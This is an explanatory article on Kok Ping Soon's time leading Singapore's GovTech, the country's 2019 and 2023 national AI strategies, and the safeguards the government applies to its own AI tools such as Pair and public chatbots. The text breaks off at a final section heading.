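# Kok Ping Soon and Responsible AI in Singapore's Public Services

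## Kok's post at GovTech and Singapore's two AI strategies

Kok Ping Soon ran the Government Technology Agency of Singapore (GovTech) from 1 May 2018 until 1 June 2023. GovTech builds and runs shared digital systems for Singapore's public agencies. On the day he left, Kok became chief executive of the Singapore Business Federation, the national business chamber. According to his Business Times author page, *Kok Ping Soon*, he still held that post in August 2026, when he published an article on AI and jobs.

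Singapore published its first national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy in November 2019, a year and a half into Kok's time at GovTech, and its second, National AI Strategy 2.0, in December 2023, six months after he left. Responsible AI means building and using AI so that it is safe, fair and reliable, and so that someone is accountable for its results. Much of the government's work on responsible AI came after Kok left, and the credit or blame for that work belongs primarily to ministers and to the people who ran GovTech after him.

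Kok came to GovTech as a general administrator. He had been a deputy secretary at the Ministry of Manpower, where he worked on workplace safety, training policy and digitalisation. Before that he had worked on national security coordination in the Prime Minister's Office, and earlier he had held posts at the trade ministry, the tourism board and the Economic Development Board. These details come from the appointment notice, *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group appoints new Chief Executive* (2018), now on the website of the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). According to the notice, Kok's predecessor, Jacqueline Poh, had helped rebuild the government's own skills in data science and AI, so GovTech already had people working on AI when Kok arrived. GovTech's chairman said he expected Kok to attend to the staff and their culture.

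### GovTech and the offices above it

The government formed GovTech in October 2016, when it restructured the Info-communications Development Authority. GovTech is a statutory board, a public body that does government work outside the ministries and has its own board of directors. In May 2017 the government gathered its digital work into a group under the Prime Minister's Office. In that group, the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office planned and prioritised projects, and GovTech was the "implementing agency".

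The chairman of GovTech's board was also the permanent secretary, the most senior civil servant, for Smart Nation and Digital Government. Ng Chee Khern held both posts when Kok arrived, and Joseph Leong held them when Kok left. Kok therefore answered to a board whose chairman also headed the policy office, and both men answered to ministers. The national AI strategies came from ministers and the policy office, while GovTech's chief executive answered for what the agency built. This division is the best guide to who did what, although it is never exact, since engineers settle many questions that no minister sees.

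Smart Nation, which began in 2014, is Singapore's national programme for using digital technology in government, the economy and society. The Digital Government Blueprint, published in June 2018, was its plan for digitalising public services. Kok had started only a month earlier, so he is very unlikely to have been its main author, but he was responsible for carrying it out. In its notice of the change of leadership, GovTech (2023) wrote that Kok "spearheaded the implementation" of the Blueprint.

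The notice goes on to list what GovTech developed or set up under him:

- a common set of software components for agencies, and a commercial cloud service for government
- a cybersecurity operations centre
- a Digital Academy to train public officers (anyone employed in the public service)
- the pandemic contact-tracing tools TraceTogether and SafeEntry

The list in the farewell notice includes no AI systems or AI safeguards. Farewell notices are friendly, so GovTech would probably have mentioned a major AI achievement if it had one. The omission doesn't prove that GovTech did little with AI in those five years, but it suggests that in early 2023 the agency thought of Kok's record in terms of platforms, people and the pandemic.

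### The 2019 strategy

Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, unveiled the first strategy on 13 November 2019. MDDI's release, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Unveiled* (2019), assigns the national agenda to the National AI Office, which the government had set up inside the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office six weeks earlier. The release mentions neither Kok nor GovTech.

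The plan itself, Smart Nation's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, starts from the view that the bottleneck is often not the technology but the redesign of processes and rules around it. Its authors therefore put deployment first and chose five national projects to begin with:

- Freight: AI to plan and pool truck trips, starting with those to and from the sea port, so that fewer lorries run empty or wait in line.
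- Municipal services: a chatbot that takes a resident's complaint, asks for the missing details and sends it to the right agency. Ten agencies and 16 town councils shared this work, with more than a million cases a year.
- Chronic disease: personal risk scores for conditions such as diabetes, and, as a first step, a system that reads retinal photographs for three eye diseases.
- Education: automated marking of English work, with a pilot in 2020, and lessons that adapt to each pupil.
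- Border clearance: fully automated immigration checks for all travellers, with AI helping officers to judge a traveller's risk before arrival.

Four of the five projects involve services that people get from the state or from public institutions. They illustrate the strategy's best-known phrase about government, that AI would help it deliver "anticipatory and personalised services". A personalised service, such as a lesson or a care plan, is fitted to one person. "Anticipatory" means, roughly, that the state acts before anyone asks. The municipal project included sensors to warn of lift faults before a breakdown, and the health project was meant to find patients at risk before complications set in. Both kinds of service need a lot of data about people, which is one reason trust comes up so often in the strategy.

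In the foreword, Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong listed "maintaining public trust" among the social challenges that AI would bring, along with cyberattacks and breaches of privacy. The vision for 2030 was that Singaporeans would trust AI in their lives because they understood its benefits and implications. The strategy also states that as the state and companies use AI to "automate, detect, and predict", they must guard against diluting the responsibilities and accountabilities that people and institutions owe one another.

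The measures behind those words dealt mostly with business. The Model AI Governance Framework, which Singapore had published in January 2019, gave detailed guidance to private organisations. An industry-led council on the ethical use of AI and data advised on commercial uses. The government promised codes of practice for particular sectors, training in AI ethics for professionals, and technical tools to make a model's reasoning easier to explain. The chapter on trust has no comparable rules for the government's own use of AI on citizens. According to the release, the work would build on the trust that citizens already had in the government and the private sector to use AI responsibly. This leaves open what a citizen could do if that trust turned out to be misplaced.

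### National AI Strategy 2.0

The main change between the two strategies was in the technology. In *AI in the Public Service* (2025), an article in ETHOS, a journal for Singapore's public service, officials explained that the first strategy had concentrated on foundations and on specialised uses in chosen sectors. Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write, summarise and answer questions. They made AI usable by people with no specialist knowledge, and the government decided that it needed broader ambitions. In an interview in ETHOS's *Putting Our Feet to The Fire* (2025), Andrea Phua dated this realisation to 2022 and 2023 and recalled watching a young nephew generate an image with AI at home.

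Those years overlap with Kok's last months at GovTech, so he may have taken part in early discussions, though GovTech did not mention any in its farewell notice. One consultation that fed into the strategy, a gathering of 27 AI professionals with links to Singapore, took place in July 2023, after he had left. Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, unveiled the strategy on 4 December 2023 at the opening dinner of a conference on AI (Malay Mail, 2023).

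The text, the Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), has the motto "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World" and two goals. Excellence means developing a few areas in which Singapore can be among the best. Empowerment means giving people, businesses and communities the ability to use AI with confidence and judgement. Underneath is a rather bureaucratic frame of three "systems", ten "enablers" and fifteen actions, to be carried out over three to five years:

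| System | Enablers |
|---|---|
| Activity drivers | Industry, government, research |
| People and communities | Talent, capabilities, placemaking (a physical site for the AI community) |
| Infrastructure and environment | Compute, data, trusted environment, international leadership |

The main task for public agencies is Action 3, which is to make the public service more productive and offer citizens something new. Agencies with specialist knowledge of a field, such as health or education, write and lead an AI strategy for that field. Agencies in charge of functions that every part of government needs, such as finance, human resources and service delivery, choose particular lines of work to improve with AI. The centre supplies money for promising uses, computing power, help with sharing data between agencies, and "facilitative" policy guidelines. All public officers are to reach a basic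 level of AI literacy. The examples are modest, such as transcription for staff who answer the public, or software that spots odd transactions to help fight money laundering. Under Action 12, the government would also open more of its data to outside AI developers for uses that serve the public good.

On trust, the stated aim is an environment in which people can be confident that their interests are protected when they deal with AI. The authors were franker about uncertainty than their predecessors in 2019. They wrote that "no party has full sight of the risks", and the risks they listed run from biased or wrong outputs, through scams and cyberattacks, to fears of losing control of AI altogether. Two actions follow:

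- Action 13 concerns rules. The government would update its governance frameworks, spell out who is responsible for what along the AI supply chain, work on ways of evaluating models, and match the strictness of any measure to the risk. The text contrasts AI in a video game with AI that helps a manager choose whom to hire.
- Action 14 concerns security. It covers everyone who runs a system with AI in it, and among the methods it proposes are joint "red teams", groups that attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

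### Public services and safeguards in the two strategies

The strategies differ most in where AI would be used in government. The 2019 strategy planned a handful of large projects, each with a named problem and a first step that an outsider could check later. By 2023 the government wanted AI in ordinary office work across many agencies, which is a bigger change but harder to follow from outside. The 2019 projects also began from what a resident, patient or traveller would notice, whereas Action 3 puts the productivity of the public service first and the citizen's benefit second. Officials would no doubt reply that higher productivity benefits citizens, and often it will, but an office can also spend the time it saves on work the public never sees.

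The 2019 strategy stated the principle of accountability and gave companies a framework, and the second strategy made the safeguards more concrete by adding risk tiers, testing, security standards and clearer responsibilities. By then Singapore also had AI Verify, a government-backed toolkit that companies could use to test their systems against a set of principles. Most of this was still guidance, under a regime that the second strategy calls "pro-innovation". Action 3, which is addressed to agencies, doesn't set a test that a public system must pass before citizens use it, or name an official who must answer when the system is wrong. A national strategy may be the wrong place for such detail. If these safeguards exist, they are in the government's internal rules and the tools that GovTech built later.

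### The strategy since 2023

National AI Strategy 2.0 is still in force, though the government has added to it. In February 2026 the government set up a National AI Council, which Wong, now prime minister, chairs. On 20 May 2026 the digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced ten refreshed priorities, one for each enabler. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) summarises them.

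The most prominent addition is a set of four national AI Missions, in advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity (air, sea and land transport) and healthcare. According to the Government of Singapore's *NAIS update*, these sectors produced about 40% of the country's GDP in 2025. The missions resemble the five projects of 2019 in that each addresses a problem in a particular field, but their purpose is more clearly economic. Healthcare and freight are covered in both lists. The other three fields from 2019, municipal services, schools and border clearance, do not have their own missions.

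A separate priority for public services is to "embed AI more deeply across Government" and make it a routine part of public officers' work. All officers will have to complete an AI literacy course. Some newer tools continue the idea behind the 2019 municipal chatbot. One guides people through a police report so that investigators get the details they need. Another, Chat.Gov.SG, which GovTech helped to build with OpenAI, answers questions in plain language and points citizens to schemes they may qualify for. Citizens have to start using both themselves, so the tools fall some way short of the anticipatory service that the first strategy described.

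In the update, the government promises officers new guidance on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), with stronger expectations about data security, accountability and oversight where the risk is higher. It will also assess whether Singapore needs "horizontal" AI legislation, meaning one law for AI across all sectors. It has not committed to passing one and still prefers to try voluntary frameworks first.

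Ministers have become more direct about control. In September 2026, more than three years after Kok left GovTech, Wong wrote on social media that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight". AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026) quotes the post. The same week, according to AsiaOne's *Public good is Singapore's 'North Star' for its AI vision* (2026), Teo argued that people must be able to trust a technology before they can regularly rely on it. She also said that Singapore, with no ready playbook for AI safety, had chosen to be clear about its purpose.

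## What Kok has said about technology and AI

While he ran GovTech, Kok spoke in public mostly about how to design and fund digital services. He has said much more about AI since he left, but as a spokesman for business. No public remarks by him have turned up on how a government should test its AI systems, who should oversee them, or what guardrails they need (filters that block what a system shouldn't take in or put out). Readers can only infer his views on those questions from what he said about consent, security, budgets and management.

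### Starting from the citizen

In late June 2018, Kok told an international media conference in Singapore that the government already had plenty of online services. He wanted to rebuild the processes behind the forms instead of "taking existing forms and putting them onto the web", according to GovTech's *Doing things differently, not just digitally* (2018).

Kok blamed the old way of working, which he called a "linear value chain". Policy makers wrote a policy, operations staff turned it into specifications, and a supplier built the system. This suited the ministries, but citizens had to work out for themselves how to deal with each one. A new mother had to go to one agency to register the birth, another for the Baby Bonus (a state benefit for parents) and another for the child's medical records. Moments of Life, an app that the government launched that month, put these tasks in one place,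 with a single form for the birth and the bonus. It also showed parents how full the nearby childcare centres were. He hoped to do something similar for people looking for work and for retirees.

He also wanted citizens to help design the services. He said they had been "the subject of study" in the old focus groups, and now the government would build with them, because "who better to tell us where the pain points are than the citizens themselves?" The following February he gave an example from the app: "People say they want a dashboard, okay; we put in a dashboard."

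Kok's method works well for things users can see. A parent will notice a missing dashboard, but is much less likely to notice that software has sorted their application into the wrong category. An agency that used the method with an AI system would learn early what people wanted and what annoyed them, but it would need another way to find errors that people outside the agency can't see.

### Learning from technology companies

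At the same conference, Kok conceded that the idea of delighting citizens "might be foreign to governments", which have no revenue to maximise. On a panel at an event held by the research firm IDC, apparently in late 2018, he said that GovTech now compared itself with private companies rather than other governments. He said Chinese companies in particular were "really embracing technology and building intelligent systems".

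That is one of the few remarks from his GovTech years that come close to discussing AI, and he didn't develop it. The report on the panel by GovInsider, a government technology news site, was mostly about management. Kok thought his own agency was "far from being a digital organisation". He wanted to retrain project managers, who keep projects on schedule, as product owners, who are responsible for whether the product meets users' needs. He also wanted written playbooks for agile development (building software in short rounds and revising it based on user feedback) and competitions to bring in new ideas.

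His priority for the year ahead was "digital inclusion", by which he meant getting people at every level of society to use the services and helping some 200,000 small and medium-sized firms do business digitally. The emphasis matters because companies are an awkward model for a government. Unlike a company, a public agency can't ignore people who cost too much to serve, and the people it serves usually have nowhere else to go if they dislike how its systems treat them. In his remarks on inclusion, Kok addressed access but not what someone can do when an "intelligent system" gets their case wrong.

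### Consent and security in the design

Kok came closer to discussing safeguards at a dialogue with IT managers on 20 February 2019, where he described two controls that belong in the design of a system. GovTech wrote up the dialogue in *How the government is building citizen centric digital services* (2019).

GovTech was replacing separate ministry systems with shared components that agencies could fit together, which made it easy for ministries to share data. Kok said they could do so when citizens consented through MyInfo, a store of personal details that the government has already verified. Citizens who consent have fewer forms to fill in.

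The other was the classification of systems by the sensitivity of their information. Kok estimated that more than 70% of government IT systems could run on commercial cloud services, "with the right classification". Systems graded "restricted" or below could move, while confidential ones would stay in the government's data centre. He also told managers not to take a cloud provider's security for granted, and to keep asking whether their own architecture was "designed with security in mind".

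Both controls also apply to AI, though consent applies less completely. An agency has to ask how sensitive documents are before sending them to a commercial AI model, just as it would before moving a database to the cloud. Consent covers sharing data between offices, but it doesn't settle what an agency may infer from the data or whether the inference is right. Someone can agree to share an accurate record of their income and still get a wrong answer about a benefit.

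### Small experiments and staged money

Kok's fullest account of how the government tries out new technology is in *Smart fellows*, a Global Government Forum interview from his last weeks at GovTech in 2023. A team there might, for example, want a tool to sort letters from the public by urgency.

The team can first spend up to S$250,000 over six months on experimental work without normal procurement. A rough version is enough to find out whether the idea works. "For innovation to happen, initially you don't need a big amount of money," Kok said. If the results look promising, the project's managers can spend up to S$2 million on tools or services from suppliers the government has already approved, without a full tender.

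For large development projects, GovTech worked out a different arrangement with the Ministry of Finance. Finance managers approve the general concept, then release money for one "sprint", or short round of development, at a time. They don't ask for a full specification at the start because, as Kok put it, "we've not decided yet what to build". Before each sprint, the project's managers must convince the finance managers that this is "a worthwhile problem to solve" and that the method, measures of success and cost estimates are sound.

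These checks are well suited to preventing a common failure in government IT: expensive systems that meet their specifications but that nobody needs. A bad idea can be dropped after six months at a cost of S$250,000, and a large project has to be justified repeatedly. Small trials also limit how many people a faulty tool can harm.

None of the checks Kok described covers safety. The letter-sorting tool could address a real problem, stay within budget and sort nine in ten letters correctly, yet the letters it missorts might come mostly from people who write poor English. A careful team would include this in its measures of success, but the funding process does not require it. Cost is also a poor guide to risk, since a cheap tool can affect many people. However, Kok was explaining how projects are funded, and they had other rules to meet. GovTech also regulated data protection and security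 across the public sector.

One story from the interview does involve something like AI. GovTech had a fellowship that paired experienced technologists from private companies with officials who knew the bureaucracy well. One fellow wanted to make an autonomous robot work beyond its operator's line of sight. Kok let him hire a team, and during the pandemic "we had robot dogs running around, helping with social distancing". This is probably the robot that GovTech's *30 per cent increase in FY2020 ICT spend to accelerate digitalisation* (2020) describes as AI-powered and tested in a public park. Kok told the story to show what talented people do when they have room to work.

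### Leaders who ask questions, and tools that few must use

In the same interview, Kok said he didn't want permanent secretaries to become programmers, but he wanted them "to know enough to be dangerous: to ask the right questions". GovTech gave them its own training, including a course it developed with Harvard's Kennedy School. When asked whether Singapore now had leaders who understood digital technology, Kok answered "Not yet" and added that he was trying.

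This idea may be his most useful for responsible AI, because people need to be able to ask questions about a system before they can take responsibility for it. But its value depends on which questions leaders learn to ask. Kok's examples were about steering a team and understanding what technology needs. A permanent secretary with that training would be well placed to ask why a project is late but might not think to ask how often the system gives wrong answers.

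Kok was wary of making agencies use common tools. He thought each agency should define its own problem and the result it wants, and GovTech should win it over with products that are "better, faster, cheaper" than what it has. "Be careful what you mandate!" he warned. He made an exception for Singpass, the national digital identity. The government had stopped agencies from running their own login systems, and Kok thought this mandate was central to Singpass's success. By 2023, 97% of residents over 15 used Singpass.

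The general rule makes sense for a product that saves an agency time. It fits safety checks less well, because they usually make a project slower and more expensive, and mainly benefit people outside the agency. If agencies adopt only what is faster and cheaper, those that most need a check may be the last to adopt one. Kok's exception for Singpass suggests that he would have accepted a mandate where everyone gains from a single standard, though he was talking about logins rather than safety checks.

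### AI in the spending briefings

Each year GovTech told the technology industry how much the government expected to spend on information and communications technology. The announcements show AI becoming a larger part of the government's plans while Kok led GovTech.

The government expected to spend S$3.8 billion on ICT in FY2021, including over S$500 million on AI in the public sector, according to GovTech's *Increased ICT spending in FY2021 to accelerate Government digitalisation* (2021). GovTech had built shared platforms for analysing video, processing language, detecting fraud and personalising services, so that an agency could start using AI without paying for everything itself. GovTech's main example was the automated marking of English work, one of the five national projects of 2019.

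The total was the same a year later. In *Government's FY22 ICT spending to hold steady, close to $4 billion* (2022), GovTech put the value of projects using AI, sensors or data science at S$2 billion, up from S$0.79 billion. The category is so wide that it is unclear how much of the S$2 billion, or of the increase, went to AI. One of the two examples was a system to monitor energy and water use in schools, and the other was automatic transcription for the courts, which were still exploring it.

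Projected ICT spending for FY2023 was S$3.3 billion, and GovTech's *Government projected to spend more than $3 billion on ICT in FY23* (2023) has no separate figure for AI. GovTech included a quotation from Kok in each of these releases. He talked about cloud computing, work for small firms and, in 2021, the results of user surveys. The releases discuss AI only outside his quotations.

AI came up at the industry briefing of 24 May 2023, a week before Kok left, but other speakers presented it. Kevin Ng of GovTech and Thao Dang of the consultancy Thoughtworks spoke about tools to help developers work faster, including Pair, the government's own AI assistant for public officers. Henry Chang, Kok's deputy, mentioned the carbon footprint of AI. Hirdaramani reports in *Singapore's digital government to prioritise industry collaborations, sustainable procurement* that Kok's own message was that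 agencies should buy more ready-made software, and quotes him as saying, "We need to break the mindset that the government is very unique."

### AI in business

Kok seems to have made no public comment on National AI Strategy 2.0. The nearest thing is *Rising to a new reality*, a set of Budget proposals that the Singapore Business Federation published with the accounting firm KPMG in January 2024. It recommends technology partnerships with other countries, partly because mixed teams would help in "mitigating the bias and risks" of AI. Kok co-signed the foreword, which covers digital technology only in general terms, and it is unclear who wrote the passage on bias.

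Most of his known remarks on AI date from 2026, when it was still one of many subjects he discussed. The Business Times lists ten articles under his name since late 2024. Only one has AI in its title, and most of the others are about trade, foreign workers and the economy.

Kok's main concern has been the gap in AI adoption between large and small firms. In 2024, 14.5% of small and medium-sized firms had adopted AI, against 62.5% of larger ones. He and Marcus Lam, executive chairman of PwC Singapore, discussed the reasons in a 12 February 2026 article, *Helping SMEs sustain, not just adopt, AI will be key for Singapore*. Employees at small firms often use AI tools on their own, outside the company's systems, so the company loses the benefit when they leave. One shipping company with about 30 staff tried AI and went back to manual work because the recurring fees outgrew the benefits and staff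 lacked confidence using the tools. Lam and Kok wanted more generous grants, industry-specific advice, and training based on employees' daily work.

A week earlier, the Singapore Business Federation had published a survey in which 43% of firms named data privacy and security as an obstacle to adopting AI, compared with 49% for cost and 48% for lack of expertise. Kok commented in the federation's *AI, Data Analytics and IoT Set to Shape the Next Phase* that firms needed skills and confidence to go beyond "superficial adoption". He said the remaining question was "how fast and how effectively we can move".

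He was similarly upbeat about the 2026 Budget, whose National AI Council and AI Missions he thought could make Singapore "one of the world's first AI-ready nations". The federation added in *SBF welcomes the 2026 Budget as a forward-looking and pragmatic roadmap* that firms could now "scale AI responsibly", but didn't explain what that would involve. Some other executives were more specific. Md Nur reported in *Tech leaders welcome Singapore's Budget 2026 AI push but flag execution risks* that Jess O'Reilly of Workday wanted guardrails and human accountability for AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions for a user), and that Raen Lim of Qualtrics wanted Singapore to treat trust "like national infrastructure". Both work for companies that sell business software, so they have their own reasons to raise the subject. Kok speaks for a chamber of over 34,000 companies, many of which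 are still working out where to start with AI.

Kok did bring up governance in an interview with The Edge Singapore from around March 2026. In *Business not as usual*, Kwan Wei Kevin Tan summarises four reasons Kok gave for the gap between firms: messy data, the difficulty of connecting AI to company systems, missing skills, and risk and governance. Small companies often lack the resources that large ones have to manage security, compliance and accountability. By this account, the firms that most need help adopting AI are also the least equipped to control it. The remedies he then discussed were mostly training and better data.

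Kok also said in the interview that he was training small firms as he had once trained agencies at GovTech, with technical and operations staff in the same room and senior leaders involved. He had learned that good projects were not enough, because "the adoption rate, even within government agencies, is quite slow". This was a candid admission from GovTech's former chief executive, and it shows a drawback of his reluctance to make tools compulsory.

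### Jobs, career ladders and robots

Kok made his most developed argument about AI in *AI will affect jobs unevenly. Singapore's response must be just as targeted*, an article of 26 August 2026. The argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of AI. What he calls cognitive AI, such as large language models, drafts documents, writes code and does research, so it affects office work first. Embodied AI is built into robots, vehicles and machines, and affects factories, ports and building sites.

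He worries about the first kind because young lawyers, accountants and programmers pick up context and judgement by doing the groundwork. If AI takes over that work, a firm may still want senior people but hire fewer juniors, and then "the career ladder will be weakened at the bottom". He worries much less about embodied AI because many physical trades in Singapore are short of workers. He argues that robots would sustain businesses in these trades that might otherwise rely on more foreign labour or leave the country.

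His proposals follow from this distinction:

- The government, schools and employers should redesign junior jobs in exposed fields such as law and finance, with more apprenticeships and supervised projects.
- Singapore should deploy robots "aggressively" where labour is scarce, and could charge employers a higher levy on foreign workers for jobs that machines can do.
- Training should differ by age, with mentors and first jobs for the young, and routes into actual vacancies for people in mid-career.
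- Firms should change their technology and their jobs together, and share the gains with workers.

The levy is a surprising idea from the head of a business chamber. Three months earlier, the federation had complained in *SBF Welcomes Economic Strategy Review and Calls for Strong Implementation* about the pressure from across-the-board levy increases. The two positions are compatible because Kok's levy would apply only to jobs where robots are a practical alternative, but someone would have to decide which jobs those are.

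Kok gives limited evidence for his view that young workers miss out at first when firms adopt AI. He cites a fall in the share of graduates who find full-time permanent work within six months, from 87.5% in 2022 to 74.4% in 2025. He writes that AI is not the only reason but that "there is a correlation". Only months earlier, in the interview with The Edge, he had attributed the hiring slowdown to the economy and geopolitics rather than AI. A correlation over three years is not enough to show which explanation is right. He also cites a trade ministry study, which found that early adopters of AI had higher revenue and more employees in total. The early job gains went mostly to better-paid and mid-career local workers, which fits his view, but the study also found that the gains spread to other workers as firms became better at using AI.

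Kok came closest to discussing human oversight at a Business Times roundtable the day after the article appeared. He warned that workers can fall into "cognitive surrender", when the answers "look so pretty and correct, you just run with it". He said employers should redesign junior jobs so that people still go through the learning process and "learn how to challenge AI". Elysia Tan (2026) published excerpts from the roundtable in *Bringing tech and people together for Singapore's AI future*.

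Kok was talking about companies, but ministries face the same problem. Requiring a person to check the AI's work does little good if that person has never done the work and can't tell a good answer from a plausible one. His suggestion that junior staff keep doing some of the groundwork is reasonable, but it gives up part of the time AI is supposed to save, and he didn't say how much of that loss employers should accept.

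## Human responsibility, testing and guardrails in government AI

Singapore's government uses four main safeguards for its AI systems. Accountability means a named official must answer for the result. Human oversight means a person can check, correct or stop what a system does. Developers test each system before release to find out how it fails. Guardrails are filters that run while people use the system. Officials often mention all four together, but each misses different mistakes.

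### One wrong answer and four safeguards

Suppose a resident's employer has cut his hours, and he asks a government chatbot which financial aid he qualifies for. The chatbot replies, in clear and friendly English, that he earns too much for one scheme. But it has used last year's income limit, and he qualifies under the current one.

The case is invented, but the government was working towards such a service by mid-2023. In *STACKx Data & AI 2023 (Opening Remarks)*, Janil Puthucheary (2023), then the minister in charge of GovTech, described experiments with SupportGoWhere, a government website for finding aid. Citizens would give their "personal story" without knowing how the schemes were organised, and the site would suggest the ones they needed.

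Accountability gives the agency a reason to prevent mistakes and gives the resident someone to complain to. It doesn't catch errors by itself, because the resident will complain only if he suspects the answer is wrong. It is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to a letter, because an officer who signs a letter has at least seen it, while nobody at the agency may have read the chatbot's reply.

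Human oversight would catch the error if an officer who knew the current limit read the reply before it went out. Few chatbots work this way, because they are meant to answer without waiting for staff. Officers can instead read a sample of conversations afterwards, which would probably reveal an outdated limit that affected hundreds of people, but might come too late for this resident. Officers also review applications for aid, which helps people whom the chatbot wrongly encourages to apply, but not this man, who was wrongly discouraged and never applies.

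Developers would catch the error in testing if they asked about incomes close to the limit and compared the replies with the current rules. They would miss a limit that changed after launch unless they repeated the tests, and they could miss a household nobody had thought to include.

A guardrail that checks for insults or leaked personal data would let the reply through, since it contains neither. Other guardrails check for "hallucinations", statements that an AI system has made up, usually by comparing the reply with the documents the chatbot was given. Such a filter could stop an invented scheme, but it could miss the wrong answer if the old limit is still in the documents, because the two would match.

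### The rules of early 2023

The first safeguards for officers using large language models date from Kok's last months at GovTech, though ministers and ministries announced them. Open Government Products, a GovTech team, started work on Pair, an AI assistant for officers, about a month after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Public statements about Pair from that period don't describe any role Kok played in it.

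On 28 February 2023 a member of parliament asked which reports only civil servants would write, and how the government would check the accuracy of the rest. Puthucheary (2023), answering for the prime minister in *Implication if civil servants use ChatGPT*, said agencies would pilot Pair before any wider release. Azure OpenAI, the model's supplier, had agreed to keep the government's information confidential, and only civil servants would write anything highly confidential or sensitive. Officers using Pair remained "directly responsible" for policy decisions and for making sure their documents were accurate.

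Two further replies followed on 9 May, three weeks before Kok left. In one, MDDI's *MCI Response to PQ on Ensuring Development and Maintenance of Ethical AI* (2023), the ministry, then called the Ministry of Communications and Information, reported that the Public Service had introduced guidelines for officers who drafted documents with AI tools. Officers were accountable for their work, had to fact-check and vet the AI's output, and were not to enter sensitive information.

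In the other reply, *Leverage new AI technologies in Government services*, Teo (2023) wrote that newer AI could help public chatbots give better-tailored answers. The government first had to ensure the answers were accurate and reliable, which Teo wrote would take "a period of experimentation and testing". Teo did not say how accurate a chatbot would have to be.

The different treatment makes sense because an officer can correct a bad draft before it leaves the office, while a citizen receives a chatbot's answer directly. The rule on sensitive information also depended on the tool. By July, Puthucheary said that officers could use "relatively sensitive data" in Pair because of its special security arrangements. The government still bases its data rules on how sensitive the information is, and in May 2026 MDDI (2026) told Parliament that officers could not put sensitive or classified material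 into unapproved AI systems.

### Rebuilding the public chatbots

Hirdaramani (2023), in *Is it time to say goodbye to 'Ask Jamie'?*, reported that GovTech had already moved 21 of the government's 88 chatbots to large language models and hoped to move the rest by the end of the year. Daniel Chong, who managed the product, said GovTech had been studying the technology since June 2022 and had sped up its plans when agencies started asking for it after ChatGPT's launch.

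As a safeguard, agencies kept a store of questions with prepared answers, and the chatbot looked for the pair closest in meaning to what the citizen had typed, even in Singlish, the local form of English. Previously, staff had to write out 10 to 15 ways of asking each question. GovTech was developing a tool to draft new pairs from government documents. A person would review each pair before the chatbot could use it.

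In the aid example, this design makes the chatbot unlikely to invent a scheme, but it could still pick the wrong pair or give a reviewed answer that had since gone out of date. GovTech planned to score the answers so that agencies could find inaccurate or unhelpful ones, and to group the questions that the chatbot couldn't answer. Scoring could reveal the old income limit only if the human or automated scorer had the new one.

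### The Public Sector AI Playbook

GovTech's data science division and the National AI Office wrote a guide for officers, especially those without technical training, on how to start an AI project. Digital Government Hub's *Government Technology Agency of Singapore*, a catalogue entry, dates the guide to 2024. Much of it seems older, because the nine common uses of AI it lists include chatbots, transcription and fraud detection, but not drafting text with a large language model. It is unclear whether officials wrote it before or after Kok left.

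GovTech's *Public Sector AI Playbook* divides a project into four steps:

1. Define the problem. Officers decide whether AI suits the task, measure how the work goes now and set a target, such as cutting the hours spent by 30%.
2. Collect and assess the data. They check that it is complete, accurate and from a reliable source.
3. Choose a provider. They consider GovTech's help and the government's shared AI products before buying from a company or working with researchers.
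4. Deploy, operate and maintain the model.

Developers test a model on data kept out of its training to estimate how it will perform on new cases. After release, they keep monitoring its performance and retrain it if it gets worse.

One example in the guide also shows a form of human oversight. Enterprise Singapore, an agency that supports businesses, received up to 3,000 reports a month on small firms' concerns. Officers used to sort them all by hand, but with AI sorting them, they would need to review only 5% of the reports every other month. That seems enough for spotting trends in business complaints, but it would be far too little for decisions on aid, where an error in an unread case could cost a family money.

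The guide is part of a wider AI strategy for the government with five recommendations. It covers three of them, but not the fifth, which is to strengthen trust by establishing governance. The guide explains how to show that a project saved time, which Kok's staged funding of experiments also required, but officers would need other documents to learn who is responsible for a mistake. GovTech later wrote a separate guide to testing and guardrails for developers. According to GovTech's *Responsible AI Playbook*, the broader governance rules are in circulars from MDDI.

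### Can officers check what AI writes?

In July 2023, a month after Kok left, two academics at Singapore Management University questioned the government's reliance on individual officers. In *ChatGPT and the public service*, Ong and Allen (2023) accepted that AI could save time on research and first drafts, but asked whether the user would be "qualified and equipped to validate the output". They added that AI would produce many more supposed facts to check, often in a confident tone and with no human author to ask.

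Ong and Allen also objected that many people contribute to a government decision, so it is already hard to say who caused a mistake, and AI makes it harder. They thought that making each officer responsible for their own use of ChatGPT would settle some questions, but not those that arise once such tools become part of everyday work.

Weng Wanyi, who directed the National AI Office, replied for the government on 15 July in *Public service will manage risks of using AI* (Weng, 2023). Weng agreed that the two had identified real problems, and said that there were rules for cyber and data security, that every officer remained responsible for their work, and that the government would be "extra careful" with services that dealt with the public. Weng added that Pair had helped to improve the reply, for which the office was "fully accountable".

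This was a good demonstration of accountability, but it did not address the harder part of the objection. Weng knew what the office wanted to say and could easily tell whether Pair had changed the meaning. An officer who has no time to read a long report and asks for a summary would find that much harder, even if held responsible for the result.

Three days after Weng's reply, Puthucheary described some safeguards beyond the individual officer. The government tested the tools' accuracy and trained officers before giving them access, and applications for the public would have to meet higher standards even before a trial release. Since October 2025, all officers have also had to take an AI literacy course. The course covers the technology's limitations, MDDI (2025) told Parliament, but it doesn't give officers time to check the tools' answers.

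Meanwhile, far more officers now use the tools. Pair had about 4,000 registered users in July 2023. By August 2025, about 50,000 of the 150,000 public officers, or about a third, used it regularly (Teo, 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*). By June 2026 the share was more than half. In August 2026 a member of parliament asked how the government measured the benefits and risks of generative AI. MDDI (2026) answered that almost 70% of officers regularly used AI tools of some kind, and that agencies assessed the risks themselves and had to provide safeguards and human oversight. The reply contains no figure for errors, so it can't show how well officers check the tools' output.

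### Six principles and a testing service

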